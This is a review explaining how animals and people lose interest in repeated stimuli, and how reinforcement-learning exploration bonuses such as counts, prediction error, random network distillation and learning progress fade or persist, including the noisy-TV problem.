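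Kesner and colleagues propose that new things produce an "environment prediction error", a mismatch between what an animal perceives and what it expected. On this account, rats gradually stop switching on a light because each flash surprises them less and so motivates them less. The researchers suggest that a chain of cells carries this motivation from the back of the hypothalamus, through the septum, to the dopamine cells. If so, a fading dopamine response could partly explain why an animal loses interest, as well as being a sign that it has learned something.

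Some serotonin cells in mice lose their response to a new object after a single encounter. In *A subcortical switchboard for perseverative, exploratory and disengaged states* (2025), Ahmadlou, Shirazi and colleagues recorded from the median raphe nucleus, a small region in the brainstem. The activity of its serotonin cells rose sharply when a mouse first bit, grabbed or carried an object, but not when the mouse later returned to the same object. This comparison included only eight first contacts from four mice. The mice did pick the objects up again, so they could stay interested in an object after this response had gone.

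### Scanning people while they are bored

In *Boredom, sustained attention and the default mode network* (2018), James Danckert and Colleen Merrifield scanned healthy volunteers while they rested, while they watched for infrequent targets, and while they saw one boring and one interesting film. *Failure to launch*, the researchers' summary for general readers, describes the boring film as two men hanging laundry and the interesting one as a BBC nature documentary. The scanner tracked blood oxygen, which follows neural activity with a delay of several seconds, and the researchers looked for regions whose signals rose and fell together.

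The default mode network is a group of regions that includes areas along the midline at the front and back of the brain. *The Boredom-ADHD Nexus*, a review, describes it as most active when a person has no particular task. It contributes to mind-wandering, remembering one's past and imagining the future.

Danckert and Merrifield found activity in the rear parts of the default mode network in all four conditions, including the documentary, although reviews often link boredom to increased activity in this network. The conditions differed in the anterior insula, a region that helps detect events worth responding to. During the target task and the laundry film, its activity was anticorrelated with the network's (one tended to fall when the other rose). During the documentary, its activity rose and fell with that of both the default mode network and regions that control attention.

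Danckert and Merrifield conclude that people become bored when a task demands some engagement but is so dull that their attempts to engage fail. In her thesis, *Toward a Model of Boredom*, Merrifield suggests that boredom may interfere with switching between the default mode network and the networks people use for external tasks.

The resting scan casts doubt on the anticorrelation as a sign of boredom. *Boredom in Psychiatric Disorders* (Gurrieri, Gambini and colleagues, 2026) reports that volunteers felt similarly bored while resting, doing the target task and watching the laundry film, but the anticorrelation distinguished the task and the film from rest. It may therefore accompany the effort to attend to something dull, which nobody had asked the resting volunteers to make.

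A later thesis from the same university, *Understanding boredom proneness*, reports a similar combination of default-mode activity and reduced insula activity in healthy people. Results were mixed in a small group of patients with brain injuries, some of whom showed opposite patterns.

### Paying to avoid a boring task

In *Avoiding boredom*, Dal Mas and Wittmann (2017) measured how much people would pay to escape boredom. Dal Mas describes the method in his dissertation, *Ökonomische Entscheidungen über Langeweile und Neuheitseinflüsse auf intertemporale Entscheidungen* (2017). In the boring task, participants saw the same landscape photograph 86 times in five minutes and reported each time whether its coloured frame was blurred. In one comparison task, the photograph changed every time and they reported whether they liked it. In the other, they searched photographs for a small key or lock.

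Participants then received €6 and chose repeatedly between doing five more minutes of one of the tasks for free and paying for a song they had rated as moderately interesting, at a price that started at about 50 cents. The price of avoiding a particular task rose by 10 cents if the participant had chosen music over it more than 60% of the time, and fell by 10 cents if they had done so less than 40% of the time. Prices therefore drifted towards the amount at which the person was about equally willing to pay or do the task. The researchers drew seven of the choices at random and carried them out, so the choices had consequences.

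People accepted higher prices to avoid the boring task than to avoid the others, and their level of boredom predicted the size of the increase. When they bought music to escape boredom, activity was higher in the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain that helps people choose actions by their expected value. The insula was more active during the boring task, and this activity was related to differences in people's later choices.

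Dal Mas tested 41 people but excluded six because the task had not bored them enough, either in absolute terms or compared with the other tasks, and another five because they moved their heads too much. The imaging results from the remaining 30 therefore describe people whom the task reliably bored. The caudate activity also may not be specific to boredom, since people might show the same activity when they pay to avoid any unpleasant task. A comparison task that was equally unpleasant but not boring, such as listening to harsh noises, would help to test this.

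The apparent conflict between the raised insula activity and Danckert and Merrifield's results may come from differences between the studies. Dal Mas and Wittmann compared levels of activity between tasks, while the anticorrelation describes how activity in two regions changed together over time. The tasks also differed, since judging the frame required a response every few seconds and watching a film required none.

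Other disagreements are harder to explain this way. Mathiak, Klasen and colleagues (2013), in *Neural networks underlying affective states in a multimodal virtual environment*, scanned 13 men playing a shooting game and defined boredom as lowered mood during long stretches without goal-directed action. Gurrieri and colleagues report that during boredom, activity rose in the insula but fell in the right precuneus, a part of the default mode network, and in the hippocampus, which supports memory. In experiments by Ulrich and colleagues, however, the precuneus and the hippocampus were both more active during boredom than during flow, the state of being absorbed in a well-matched task. Boredom may differ between these situations, or the researchers may have used the same name for different things.

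### Why default-mode activity can't identify boredom

Even if the default mode network were always active during boredom, its activity wouldn't show that someone was bored. Suppose a person spends an hour in a scanner and is bored for six minutes. The network is highly active for 90% of those minutes, but also for 40% of the other 54, when the person is making plans or thinking about a holiday. The share of high activity that coincides with boredom is then

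$$\frac{0.9 \times 6}{0.9 \times 6 + 0.4 \times 54} = \frac{5.4}{27} = 20\%$$

Researchers can't reliably diagnose boredom from the network's activity alone, because the network contributes to many kinds of thought. Gurrieri and colleagues also conclude that its activity isn't specific to boredom.

Default network activity isn't even a dependable sign that attention is failing. Bogler, Vowinkel and colleagues (2017) linked more of it to better performance in a test of sustained attention (*Default Network Activity Is Associated with Better Performance in a Vigilance Task*). Insula activity is similarly unreliable as a sign of boredom. In *Effort and boredom shape our experience of time*, Wolff and colleagues (2024) propose that the insula helps combine bodily signals with feelings of both boredom and effort, so its activity might mean that a person is working hard.

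### What electrical recordings add

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages at the scalp and can follow changes within milliseconds, which scanners can't. Gurrieri and colleagues describe an experiment in which Yakobi and colleagues induced boredom and recorded people's brain activity during a task. Alpha waves became stronger, and theta waves at the front of the head became weaker. Alpha waves have about 8 to 12 cycles per second and often strengthen when people pay less attention to what they see. Frontal theta waves are slower and often accompany mental control.

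The brain's responses to individual events also shrank, including the response that follows a mistake and the P3, a positive voltage that peaks roughly 300 milliseconds after a noticeable event. Bored people thus seem to process their task and their own errors less thoroughly, as attention theories of boredom predict.

The theta result is less certain than the alpha result. Gurrieri and colleagues also cite an experiment in which theta waves along the midline became *more* synchronised just before people reported being bored. Perhaps people about to report boredom are trying to regain their concentration, but the two experiments may have measured different processes.

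None of these signals is unique to boredom. The title of *The P300 as a Marker of Waning Attention and Error Propensity* suggests a more general interpretation of the P3 (also called the P300). In *Sustained Attention is Associated with Error Processing Impairment*, Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2015) found a weaker response to errors in mentally fatigued people. In their study, 20 people took an hour-long vigilance test and 21 others did not. But an hour of watching for signals is also dull, so the test may have bored people as well as tired them. An exhausting but interesting task would better separate fatigue from boredom.

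### From engagement to search

The locus coeruleus is a small nucleus in the brainstem that supplies much of the brain with noradrenaline, a chemical messenger that affects alertness. In 2005, Gary Aston-Jones and Jonathan Cohen proposed that it shifts animals between engaging with a task and searching for something better. While a task is rewarding, the cells fire in short bursts after relevant events, which helps the animal respond to them. If the reward stays low for long enough, the cells' background activity rises and the bursts weaken. The animal then responds more readily to things outside the task and may find a better task.

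In this theory, a brief drop in payoff should make the animal concentrate harder, and only a lasting drop should make it search. Payoff is defined as reward minus cost, so to explain why students abandoned the guessing game that paid best, it would have to include information or relief from monotony.

Kane and colleagues tested the proposal in 2017 by raising the background activity of these cells in rats. The rats could keep collecting from a dwindling source of reward or spend time travelling to a fresh one. As predicted, they left the dwindling source earlier. They also responded more slowly and missed more trials, and a model in which their choices became noisier explained the early departures better than one in which they became less tolerant of low rewards. The rats may therefore have left early because their choices were less consistent, rather than because they decided sooner that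 the source was no longer worth it.

### Persisting, exploring and disengaging

Ahmadlou and colleagues found more selective controls in the median raphe nucleus. They gave each mouse 20 small, new objects for two minutes and used a statistical model to sort its behaviour into three states. In the persevering state, the mouse mostly bit, grabbed or carried one or a few objects. In the exploring state, it moved quickly from object to object, and in the disengaged state, it sat or walked about without touching any. Untreated mice divided their time roughly equally between the states.

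The researchers had genetically altered particular cells in other mice so that laser light would switch them on or off. Each type of cell had a different effect:

| Cells | Share of the nucleus | Switched off | Switched on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GABA cells, which inhibit other cells | About 60% | Almost constant persevering | Shorter contacts and more switching, but no reliable change in time spent in each state |
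| Glutamate cells of the VGluT2 type, which excite other cells | About 25% | No reliable change | More exploring, less persevering |
| Serotonin cells | 5–10% | Much more disengagement, less persevering | No reliable change |

These groups contained only four to eight mice each, compared with ten controls, but the same cells had similar effects in other tasks. Hungry mice that had learned which arm of a T-maze held food entered the empty arm more often when their glutamate cells were switched on. When the experimenters moved the food to the other arm, mice with their GABA cells switched off were more likely to keep returning to the old one. Thirsty mice with their serotonin cells switched off completed fewer trials of a task that earned them water.

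Switching on the GABA cells also sent mice into the empty arm of the maze. To find out whether these mice were exploring or just failing to persist, Ahmadlou and colleagues added useless openings to the water task. Mice with active glutamate cells investigated the openings, but mice with active GABA cells did not. Only the glutamate cells seem to drive exploration, though mice explored normally without them.

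### Is there a boredom circuit?

The disengaged mice, whose serotonin cells were silenced, resemble apathetic animals more than bored ones. They mostly ignored a box full of new objects, whereas the sign of boredom in tests on captive mink was greater interest in almost any object. Mice also avoided an opening that switched these cells off, so the effect was probably unpleasant. Switching on glutamate cells made mice search, and this seemed pleasant, because they kept returning to an opening that switched those cells on. Most researchers define boredom as an unpleasant state combined with a wish to engage, and neither manipulation seems to have produced both.

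The lateral habenula, a region that responds to unpleasant events, can suppress the serotonin cells' response to new objects. When Ahmadlou and colleagues stimulated this connection, mice became disengaged, and prolonged stimulation reduced their preference for sugar water, a common sign of anhedonia. Input from the hypothalamus had nearly the opposite effect, making mice persist.

The neighbouring dorsal raphe nucleus also affects motivation. *Dorsal raphe nucleus controls motivation-state transitions in monkeys* (Priestley, Chiew and colleagues, 2025) reports distinctive activity there when monkeys moved from a highly motivated state, typical when rewards were plentiful, to a less motivated one. Scarce rewards are not the same as monotony, however, and a monkey could stop working because of them without being bored.

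There is therefore no good evidence for a single boredom circuit. Ahmadlou and colleagues describe the median raphe as one part of a distributed system, and they did not design their experiments to induce boredom in mice. A set-point theory of boredom also requires the brain to compare how engaged an animal is with how engaged it wants to be, and none of these experiments has isolated that comparison.

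## How novelty and prediction-error bonuses change with experience

Researchers have to infer from behaviour and brain recordings why an animal loses interest in something. An artificial agent's loss of interest is easier to understand because its designer wrote the formula for its exploration bonus. Most bonuses fade in predictable surroundings, so they differ mainly in how they respond to randomness.

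Suppose an agent spends a long time with an unchanging photograph, with a coin that it sees land heads or tails, and with a screen of static:

| Bonus | Photograph | Coin | Static |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit count | Fades | Fades | Persists if every frame counts as a new state |
| Prediction error | Fades | Persists | Persists |
| Random network distillation (larger for unfamiliar images) | Fades | Fades | May persist |
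| Episodic count (restarts with every run of the task) | Fades, then returns in the next run | Fades, then returns in the next run | Persists unless the agent ignores the static |

### Counting visits

The simplest novelty bonus uses only the visit count. A common choice for the $n$th visit is

$$b_n = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

This bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.1 on the 100th and 0.01 on the 10,000th. The total over $N$ visits grows without limit, roughly as $2\sqrt{N}$. It is about 18.6 after 100 visits and 198.5 after 10,000. The agent can therefore always earn more bonus by returning to a state, but each visit earns less than the one before.

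If the agent's world consists of 100 rooms and it visits them evenly, the count bonus is 0.1 per step after 10,000 steps and 0.01 after a million. A task with a larger reward than this will determine where the agent goes. If the task gives no reward, even 0.01 is the best reward available, and the agent will keep visiting the rooms. The count bonus therefore produces something like stimulus satiation without ending exploration.

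*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) explains the use of a bonus that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of visits to a state. An agent's uncertainty about the state shrinks at the same rate, so halving it takes four times as many visits. The paper also cites a 2009 proof by Kolter and Ng that no method whose bonus shrinks as fast as $1/n$ can guarantee near-optimal behaviour. With a bonus that small, a few unlucky visits could make a good option look bad, and the agent might never try it again. An agent's bonus can therefore fade too quickly even in an environment without a noisy TV.

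Exact counts are of little use in a video game, where the same screen rarely appears twice. Bellemare and colleagues replaced them with pseudo-counts, which they calculate from a model that gives each screen a probability. If seeing a screen once makes the model raise that screen's probability a lot, the screen must have been unfamiliar. With $\rho$ as the probability before the agent sees the screen and $\rho'$ as the probability afterwards, the pseudo-count is

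$$\hat{N} = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

If a model's predicted probability of a state rises from 10% to 11% after the agent sees that state once more, the pseudo-count is 8.9. If it rises only to 10.1%, the pseudo-count is 89.9. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which most earlier agents had scored close to zero, an agent with a bonus that shrinks as the pseudo-count grows learned to pass through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms.

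The bonus for static depends on what the agent counts as the same state. If it counts exact frames, every frame is new and the bonus stays at 1. If it uses a model that only learns how often each pixel is white, the bonus eventually fades for all static, but slowly. After $n$ frames of a 100-by-100 screen, seeing one more frame raises that frame's log probability by about $1/n$ per pixel, or $10{,}000/n$ in total. The pseudo-count is then roughly $n/10{,}000$, so the bonus takes about a million frames to fall to 0.1.

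### The coin that stays interesting

A prediction-error bonus shrinks with experience only down to the noise floor, which is the average squared error of the best possible forecast. If an agent forecasts a fair coin, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, its best forecast is 0.5. That forecast is off by 0.5 on every toss, so the squared error stays at 0.25 however many tosses the agent sees. For a coin that lands heads with probability $p$, the noise floor is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.21 for a 70% coin and zero for a two-headed one.

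Now give the agent a choice between the fair coin and a learnable source whose error starts at 1 and shrinks by 10% with each visit. After $n$ visits, the error is

$$e_n = 0.9^n$$

The learnable source's prediction error is 0.59 after 5 visits, 0.35 after 10, 0.254 after 13 and 0.229 after 14. An agent that always goes where the error is larger will start with this source, switch to the coin after 14 visits, when the source's error falls below the coin's, and never return. Nearly a quarter of the source's original error will remain, although the agent could have eliminated it with more visits.

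A prediction-error bonus can still produce a lot of useful exploration, because the agent doesn't prefer the coin at first. With 50 learnable sources instead of one, the agent would make 700 visits before settling on the coin. It would switch to a noisier source earlier. Two coins tossed together have a combined error of 0.5, so the agent would switch to them after 7 visits to a single learnable source. The static screen's 10,000 pixels have a combined error of 2,500, so the agent would choose the static from the start.

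With a count bonus, the agent would divide its visits equally between the coin and the learnable source. It would waste half its time on the coin but still learn all it could from the other source. Rewards for learning progress, covered in the next section, are meant to avoid this waste.

Randomness isn't the only cause of lasting error. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, distinguish four causes:

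1. The agent has seen too few similar examples.
2. The outcome is random.
3. The model lacks necessary information or is too simple to represent the answer.
4. The training process fails to find a good solution, even though the model could represent one.

Only the first cause is a good reason to collect more data, and the size of the error doesn't show which cause is responsible. If the agent's model is too simple to learn Finnish, a source like the Finnish radio play could therefore keep the agent's attention as strongly as coin tosses do.

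### Leaving the noise out of the forecast

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. If it tries to forecast every pixel, its error will stay high and it will keep watching, although the leaves have no effect on it. Their solution, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, makes the forecast about a summary of the image instead:

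1. A neural network, which is a function with many adjustable numbers, reduces each image to a list of values called features.
2. An inverse model receives the features of two successive images and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training on this guess favours features that reflect the agent's actions.
3. A forward model receives the current features and the chosen action, and predicts the next features.
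4. The bonus is proportional to the squared error of that prediction.

As a formula, with $\phi(s_{t+1})$ as the actual next features and $\hat{\phi}(s_{t+1})$ as the predicted ones, the bonus is

$$r_t^{\text{bonus}} = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert \hat{\phi}(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

The movement of the leaves doesn't help to identify whether the agent turned left or right, so the features don't have to include it. Pathak and colleagues conclude that the agent will get no reward for reaching inherently unpredictable states. That is plausible for leaves, but less so for randomness that the agent causes. If the agent tosses a coin, the coin's movement helps to identify the agent's action, so the features may well include the coin.

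The features can also leave out too much. An inverse model that compares only two successive images may not learn to represent things that respond to the agent several steps later, such as a door that opens after a delay.

### A television in the maze

The noisy TV was a thought experiment until 2018, when Burda, Edwards and colleagues ran it as a real experiment in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. They had not noticed the problem in their tests on games, so they designed an environment to demonstrate it.

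The agent started in one room of a simulated nine-room maze, and the goal was in the room furthest away. The only reward was 1, for reaching the goal. The agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. The researchers then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel.

The researchers tested two prediction-error bonuses. One used features from an inverse model, as in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, and the other used random features from a network they never trained. An agent with no bonus never found the goal, even without the television. Without the television, agents with either bonus typically learned to reach the goal every time.

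Adding the television drastically slowed learning with both kinds of features. The inverse-model features didn't prevent this, probably because the agent controlled the channel. But when the researchers ran the experiment for long enough, some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently. Perhaps they reached it often enough by chance for its reward to outweigh the television's bonus, but the experiment doesn't show why they succeeded.

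*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* soon reported a similar trap in an ordinary game. Its Atari games occasionally repeated the agent's previous action at random, a common way to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent close to a doorway then couldn't predict whether one more step would take it into the next room. Agents with a prediction-error bonus moved back and forth between two rooms. They scored 400 on average, compared with 2,497 for agents with no exploration bonus.

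### Questions with a fixed answer

Random network distillation avoids the coin problem by changing what the agent has to predict. Instead of forecasting the next image, it has to predict how a second network will respond to the image it already has:

1. The designer creates a target network with random settings and never changes them. It converts each image into a list of numbers that mean nothing in particular.
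2. A predictor network learns to produce the same numbers from the same images.
3. The bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs.

The predictor is usually more accurate for images like those in its training, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar image. The bonus for watching a coin toss shrinks with experience because the agent sees only two outcomes and the target's response to each is fixed, so the predictor can learn both. The agent still can't forecast the next toss, but the bonus doesn't depend on that forecast.

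Burda and colleagues trained predictors on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros, with varying numbers of examples of another digit. Predictors trained on more examples of that other digit had lower error on new examples of it. An image can therefore be familiar without being an exact repeat if it resembles earlier ones closely enough.

This method raised the average score in *Montezuma's Revenge* to 8,152. In another test, agents received the bonus but no reward from the game. They sometimes collected objects that raised their score, but they had no reason to continue once it became repetitive, so their scores were not consistently high. This closely resembles losing interest in a familiar activity.

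Other agents received the game's rewards as well as the bonus. Once they had collected all the rewards they reliably could, they often kept interacting with dangerous things, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such states remain rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach. The bonus may then last longest for the activities the agent is least likely to survive.

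Design choices partly determine how quickly the bonus fades. When the researchers ran more copies of the game at once, they trained the predictor on a smaller share of the experience so that the bonus would not disappear sooner. They also divided the bonus by a running estimate of how much the agent's total bonuses varied. If all the errors shrink together, this division can enlarge the remaining bonus, so the reward the agent receives may fade more slowly than the error.

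A single random target can give unequal bonuses to states that the agent has visited equally often. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) reduces this inconsistency by using several random targets. No single prediction can match all of them, so the raw error would never reach zero, and the method therefore calculates the bonus differently. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) draws the target's output from a normal distribution and corrects for the randomness statistically, which makes it possible to analyse how the bonus converges.

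### Endlessly fresh images

Giving a predictor a fixed answer to learn for every image doesn't help much if the images never repeat. *Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with a game called Random Disco Maze, in which every piece of wall changed at each step to one of five colours, chosen at random. Even a maze with 20 pieces of wall would have about 95 trillion possible colourings.

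The agents received no reward except their exploration bonus, and touching a wall ended the run. Agents with random network distillation learned to avoid the walls but not to explore. Moving back and forth between two positions was enough to produce new images, so they could earn the bonus without going further.

Badia and colleagues' own agent used features from an inverse model, much like those in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module. These features could leave out the wall colours because the colours didn't depend on the agent's actions. The agent learned to follow each branch of the maze as far as possible before turning back. The agents differed in what counted as new. A bonus that faded faster with repetition would not have solved the problem, since the images hardly ever repeated.

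### When fading is the fault

Many engineers worry more that bonuses will fade than that they will persist. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an introduction to the field, has a section on "vanishing intrinsic rewards", which it treats as a weakness of both novelty and prediction-error bonuses.

A familiar place can lead to an unfamiliar one. Suppose a corridor connects two wings of a building, and the agent explores the left wing first. By the time it finishes, it has passed through the corridor hundreds of times, and the corridor's bonus is almost gone. If the agent hasn't yet discovered the right wing, the bonus gives it little reason to go back and look.

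*Never Give Up* counters this with an episodic bonus. An episode is one run of a task, for example from the start of a game until the player loses. The agent keeps a memory of the states it has visited during the episode, and the memory is empty again when the next episode begins. If $n$ is the number of visits to similar states in the current episode, the bonus is roughly

$$r_t^{\text{bonus}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \times \min\{\max\{\alpha_t, 1\}, 5\}$$

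The factor $\alpha_t$ comes from random network distillation and measures how unfamiliar the state is across all of training. It can multiply the bonus by up to 5 but can't reduce it, because the formula replaces any value below 1 with 1. A state new to the agent might therefore give a bonus of 5. Thousands of episodes later, the first visit to that state in each episode still gives 1 and the fourth gives 0.5. The bonus falls within an episode and recovers at the start of the next, a little like the rats' interest in a plain chamber, which revived between sessions.

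This persistence helped in *Pitfall!*, an Atari game with very rare rewards. Badia and colleagues' agent averaged 8,400 points, and they believed it was the first to score above zero without human demonstrations or similar help. It passed through 14 rooms before finding its first reward.

The persistence could also lower the agent's scores. A version with only one policy averaged −9.4 points in *Pong*, where a similar agent without an exploration bonus scored 21, the maximum. Badia and colleagues acknowledge that the exploratory behaviour "cannot be easily turned off" in a single policy. The full agent therefore learned 32 policies with different weights on the bonus, including one with a weight of zero. Using the zero-weight policy raised the *Pong* score to 19.6. However, the full agent still scored far less than the agent without a bonus in *Beam Rider*, perhaps because the policies shared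 a network and exploration interfered with learning the task.

*Never Give Up* gave each policy an equal share of the practice. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) added a controller that chose a policy for each episode, mostly according to which policies had recently earned the highest game scores. It also tried policies at random, in case the best choice had changed. With this and other improvements, Agent57 became the first deep reinforcement-learning agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a widely used Atari set. *Never Give Up* had beaten it on 51. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes a later agent built on the same design.

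The controller can in effect switch off the bonus by choosing the policy that ignores it. But it chooses based on the game score, not on whether the agent is still learning. If every policy scored zero, the scores would give it no basis for choosing a policy that left a noisy TV over one that stayed. It could also end exploration while there was still plenty to learn, because a known strategy was scoring well.

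### Renewing curiosity on purpose

A more recent method makes the bonus grow again after it has faded. In *What You Think Is What You See*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) train agents based on a vision-language model, which processes both images and text. Before acting, the agent describes in words what it expects to happen. A small network called a projector converts this forecast into visual features, and the bonus is the difference between these features and those of the image that follows.

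The projector learns quickly, often before the agent's visual network has finished improving. The bonus then shrinks too early, which Li and colleagues call "curiosity drain". When the prediction error has been almost flat for a set number of steps, their method, GLANCE, resets the projector's parameters to random values but keeps what the visual network has learned. The error jumps and the bonus returns, which gives the agent an incentive to revisit familiar states.

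During training, the error jumps at each reset and then gradually falls. Li and colleagues report that the agent's success rate rose after each jump. It might have risen anyway, so their comparison with an agent that never reset its projector is better evidence. On a box-pushing puzzle and a navigation task, the agent without resets learned reasonably well at first but did worse later.

Across five kinds of task, GLANCE also outscored similar agents without a curiosity bonus, by 0.86 to 0.81 when feedback was frequent and by 0.80 to 0.76 when it was sparse. These gains can't be attributed to the resets alone, because the comparison agents had no curiosity bonus at all. A large weight on the bonus distracted the agent from its task.

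The error and the bonus rise again because the projector has lost its training, even if the agent is looking at the same room. The renewed bonus can still be useful if the improved visual network now picks up details it missed before.

A flat error can mean that the projector has learned a shortcut, as Li and colleagues assume, but it also occurs when the agent has learned everything or has reached the noise floor. After a reset, a projector faced with coin flips would make larger errors for a while, return to the noise floor and eventually trigger another reset. The published results provide little evidence about this risk. In one task, for example, the agent crosses a frozen lake, but the researchers had turned off the setting that makes it slip at random.

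## Bonuses that reward learning instead of surprise

A bonus for prediction error keeps rewarding an agent for watching coin tosses because the agent's prediction error never reaches zero. One remedy is to reward the agent for *reducing* its error. Schmidhuber published both kinds of reward in the same year.

Schmidhuber (1991), in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, made the reward proportional to the prediction error. Such an agent becomes bored, in Schmidhuber's sense, with whatever it can already predict. Boredom needs no separate mechanism, because the agent learns to follow this reward as it would any other. But the agent can never become bored with noise, because noise remains unpredictable.

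*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) instead describes an agent that estimates how reliable its predictions are and receives the rate at which that estimate rises as its reward. Noise can then become boring too, because predictions of it stop getting more reliable. In an artificial environment with some randomness, this agent could outperform earlier ones that trained their models with methods such as random search.

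### The coin and the learnable source

In the previous section, an agent chose between a fair coin, with a squared error of 0.25 on every toss, and a learnable source, with an error of $0.9^n$ after $n$ visits. A prediction-error bonus made it abandon the source after 14 visits. A progress reward instead pays for the fall in error on each visit:

$$r_n = 0.9^n - 0.9^{n+1} = 0.1 \times 0.9^n$$

The source gives a bonus of 0.1 on the first visit and 0.023 on the fifteenth. The total never exceeds 1, the agent's initial error on the source, however often the agent returns. The coin gives no bonus if the agent already forecasts a 50% chance of heads, so the agent stays with the source. If the agent began by giving heads a 90% chance, its average error on the coin would start at 0.41. The coin would then give an average total bonus of 0.16 while the agent corrected its forecast, and nothing after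 that.

Individual rewards can be much noisier than these averages. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and the agent has learned this probability. Its squared error is 0.09 for heads and 0.49 for tails, so the error often rises or falls by 0.4 from one toss to the next. These changes cancel out in the long run. But if the designer rewards the falls and ignores the rises, the coin yields an average reward of 0.084 per toss forever, and the agent will prefer it to the source after two visits.

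### Subtracting the noise

Another approach is to estimate how much of the error is noise and reward only the rest. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, did this with a single network:

1. The network forecasts each pixel of the next image, along with the variance it expects around that forecast.
2. Training tolerates larger errors where the network has predicted a high variance. It also penalises high variance, so that the network can't treat everything as noise.
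3. The bonus is the squared error minus the predicted variance, averaged over all the pixels.

For an image of $D$ pixels, with $s_j$ as the actual value of pixel $j$, $\hat{s}_j$ as the forecast and $\hat{\sigma}_j^2$ as the predicted variance, the bonus is

$$r_t^{\text{bonus}} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\left[(s_j-\hat{s}_j)^2 - \eta\,\hat{\sigma}_j^2\right]$$

Here $\eta$ weights the noise estimate. The method assumes outcomes follow a bell curve around the forecast. With a weight of 1, an agent that has learned the fair coin's odds receives a bonus of 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. Mavor-Parker and colleagues set the weight to 2 in their main video-game tests. At that weight the bonus would be −0.25, which would give the agent a reason to avoid the coin.

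One study added an action to *Space Invaders* and *Mario* that replaced the next frame with random photographs. The study's agent then did better than agents that used random network distillation or inverse-model features, but those agents did better without the distraction.

They also found a noisy TV built into the Atari game *Bank Heist*, where the banks move to random places whenever the player's car leaves the maze and comes back. An agent with a prediction-error bonus kept driving in and out, dropping dynamite that exploded at unpredictable moments. It scored well because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car. Subtracting the noise made the agent explore more of the maze but lowered its score, so a high score in a game isn't always evidence of good exploration.

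Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the noise estimate is least reliable in places unlike those the agent has already seen. This is a serious weakness in an exploration bonus, because an agent that overestimates the noise in an unfamiliar room may leave before it has learned anything.

Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2023), in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, remove noise without estimating its size. In their example, someone bets that a hidden die will show a six, and loses. The person couldn't have predicted the loss, but can infer afterwards that the die showed another number, which fully explains it. Their agent likewise infers the random part of each outcome after seeing it, and its bonus depends on how much that part leaves unexplained. Training also discourages the agent from treating anything predictable as random, since otherwise it could explain every outcome that way and would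 never receive a bonus.

### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, returned to rewarding improvement, partly because of the evidence that people track their own learning progress. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, uses two models:

1. A dynamics model forecasts the next observation from the current observation and the agent's action.
2. When the next observation arrives, the agent calculates the logarithm of the forecast's mean squared error.
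3. An error model estimates what this figure would have been, on average, before the dynamics model's latest update.
4. The bonus is the estimated old figure minus the new one.
5. At regular intervals, the agent updates both models with the experience it has stored.

If $g(o_t,a_t)$ is the error model's estimate for observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the new log error, then

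$$r_t^{\text{bonus}} = g(o_t,a_t) - \varepsilon_t$$

The coin gives no bonus on average, because its old and new errors are the same. With the logarithm, a fall in the learnable source's error from 1 to 0.9 gives the same bonus as a fall from 0.01 to 0.009, so if the agent updated its model after every visit, the source would give a bonus of about 0.105 each time, with no limit on the total. But real networks eventually stop improving. In a test with images of handwritten digits, the bonus reached zero after about 150 training steps, both for a digit that never changed and for one followed by a random digit. Mavor-Parker and colleagues' method took about 400 steps and temporarily gave the random digits a larger bonus.

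Hou and colleagues prove that their bonus is at least proportional to the information the agent gains. They assume independent, bell-shaped noise and treat the likelihood of the data as depending on the log error. The proof sets only a minimum for the bonus, so a less informative observation could receive a larger one, even though they describe the bonus as rising with information gain.

Agents explored a simulated maze with three rooms and 2,176 places to visit. In one version, a wall in the middle room displayed random pixels. In another, standing still replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. Agents using Learning Progress Monitoring reached an average of 1,434 places with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs over ten runs, more than agents using any competing method.

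Hou and colleagues also claim that Learning Progress Monitoring did best in the maze without noise, but their own graph shows a slightly better result for a method that rewards states far from those the agent has already visited in the same run. That method reached 1,276 places, compared with about 1,269 for Learning Progress Monitoring, a figure implied by its reported average of 1,347.6 across the three versions. Oddly, its agent explored more with a noisy wall than without one, so chance differences between runs may be large compared with Learning Progress Monitoring's lead of 95 places over the next-best average.

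The drawback of avoiding noise was clearer in a task where the agent controlled a car in a valley. Without noise, Learning Progress Monitoring covered 76.5% of the possible combinations of position and speed, while four other methods covered 82% to 91%. When one action produced random observations, Learning Progress Monitoring had the highest coverage, at 67%.

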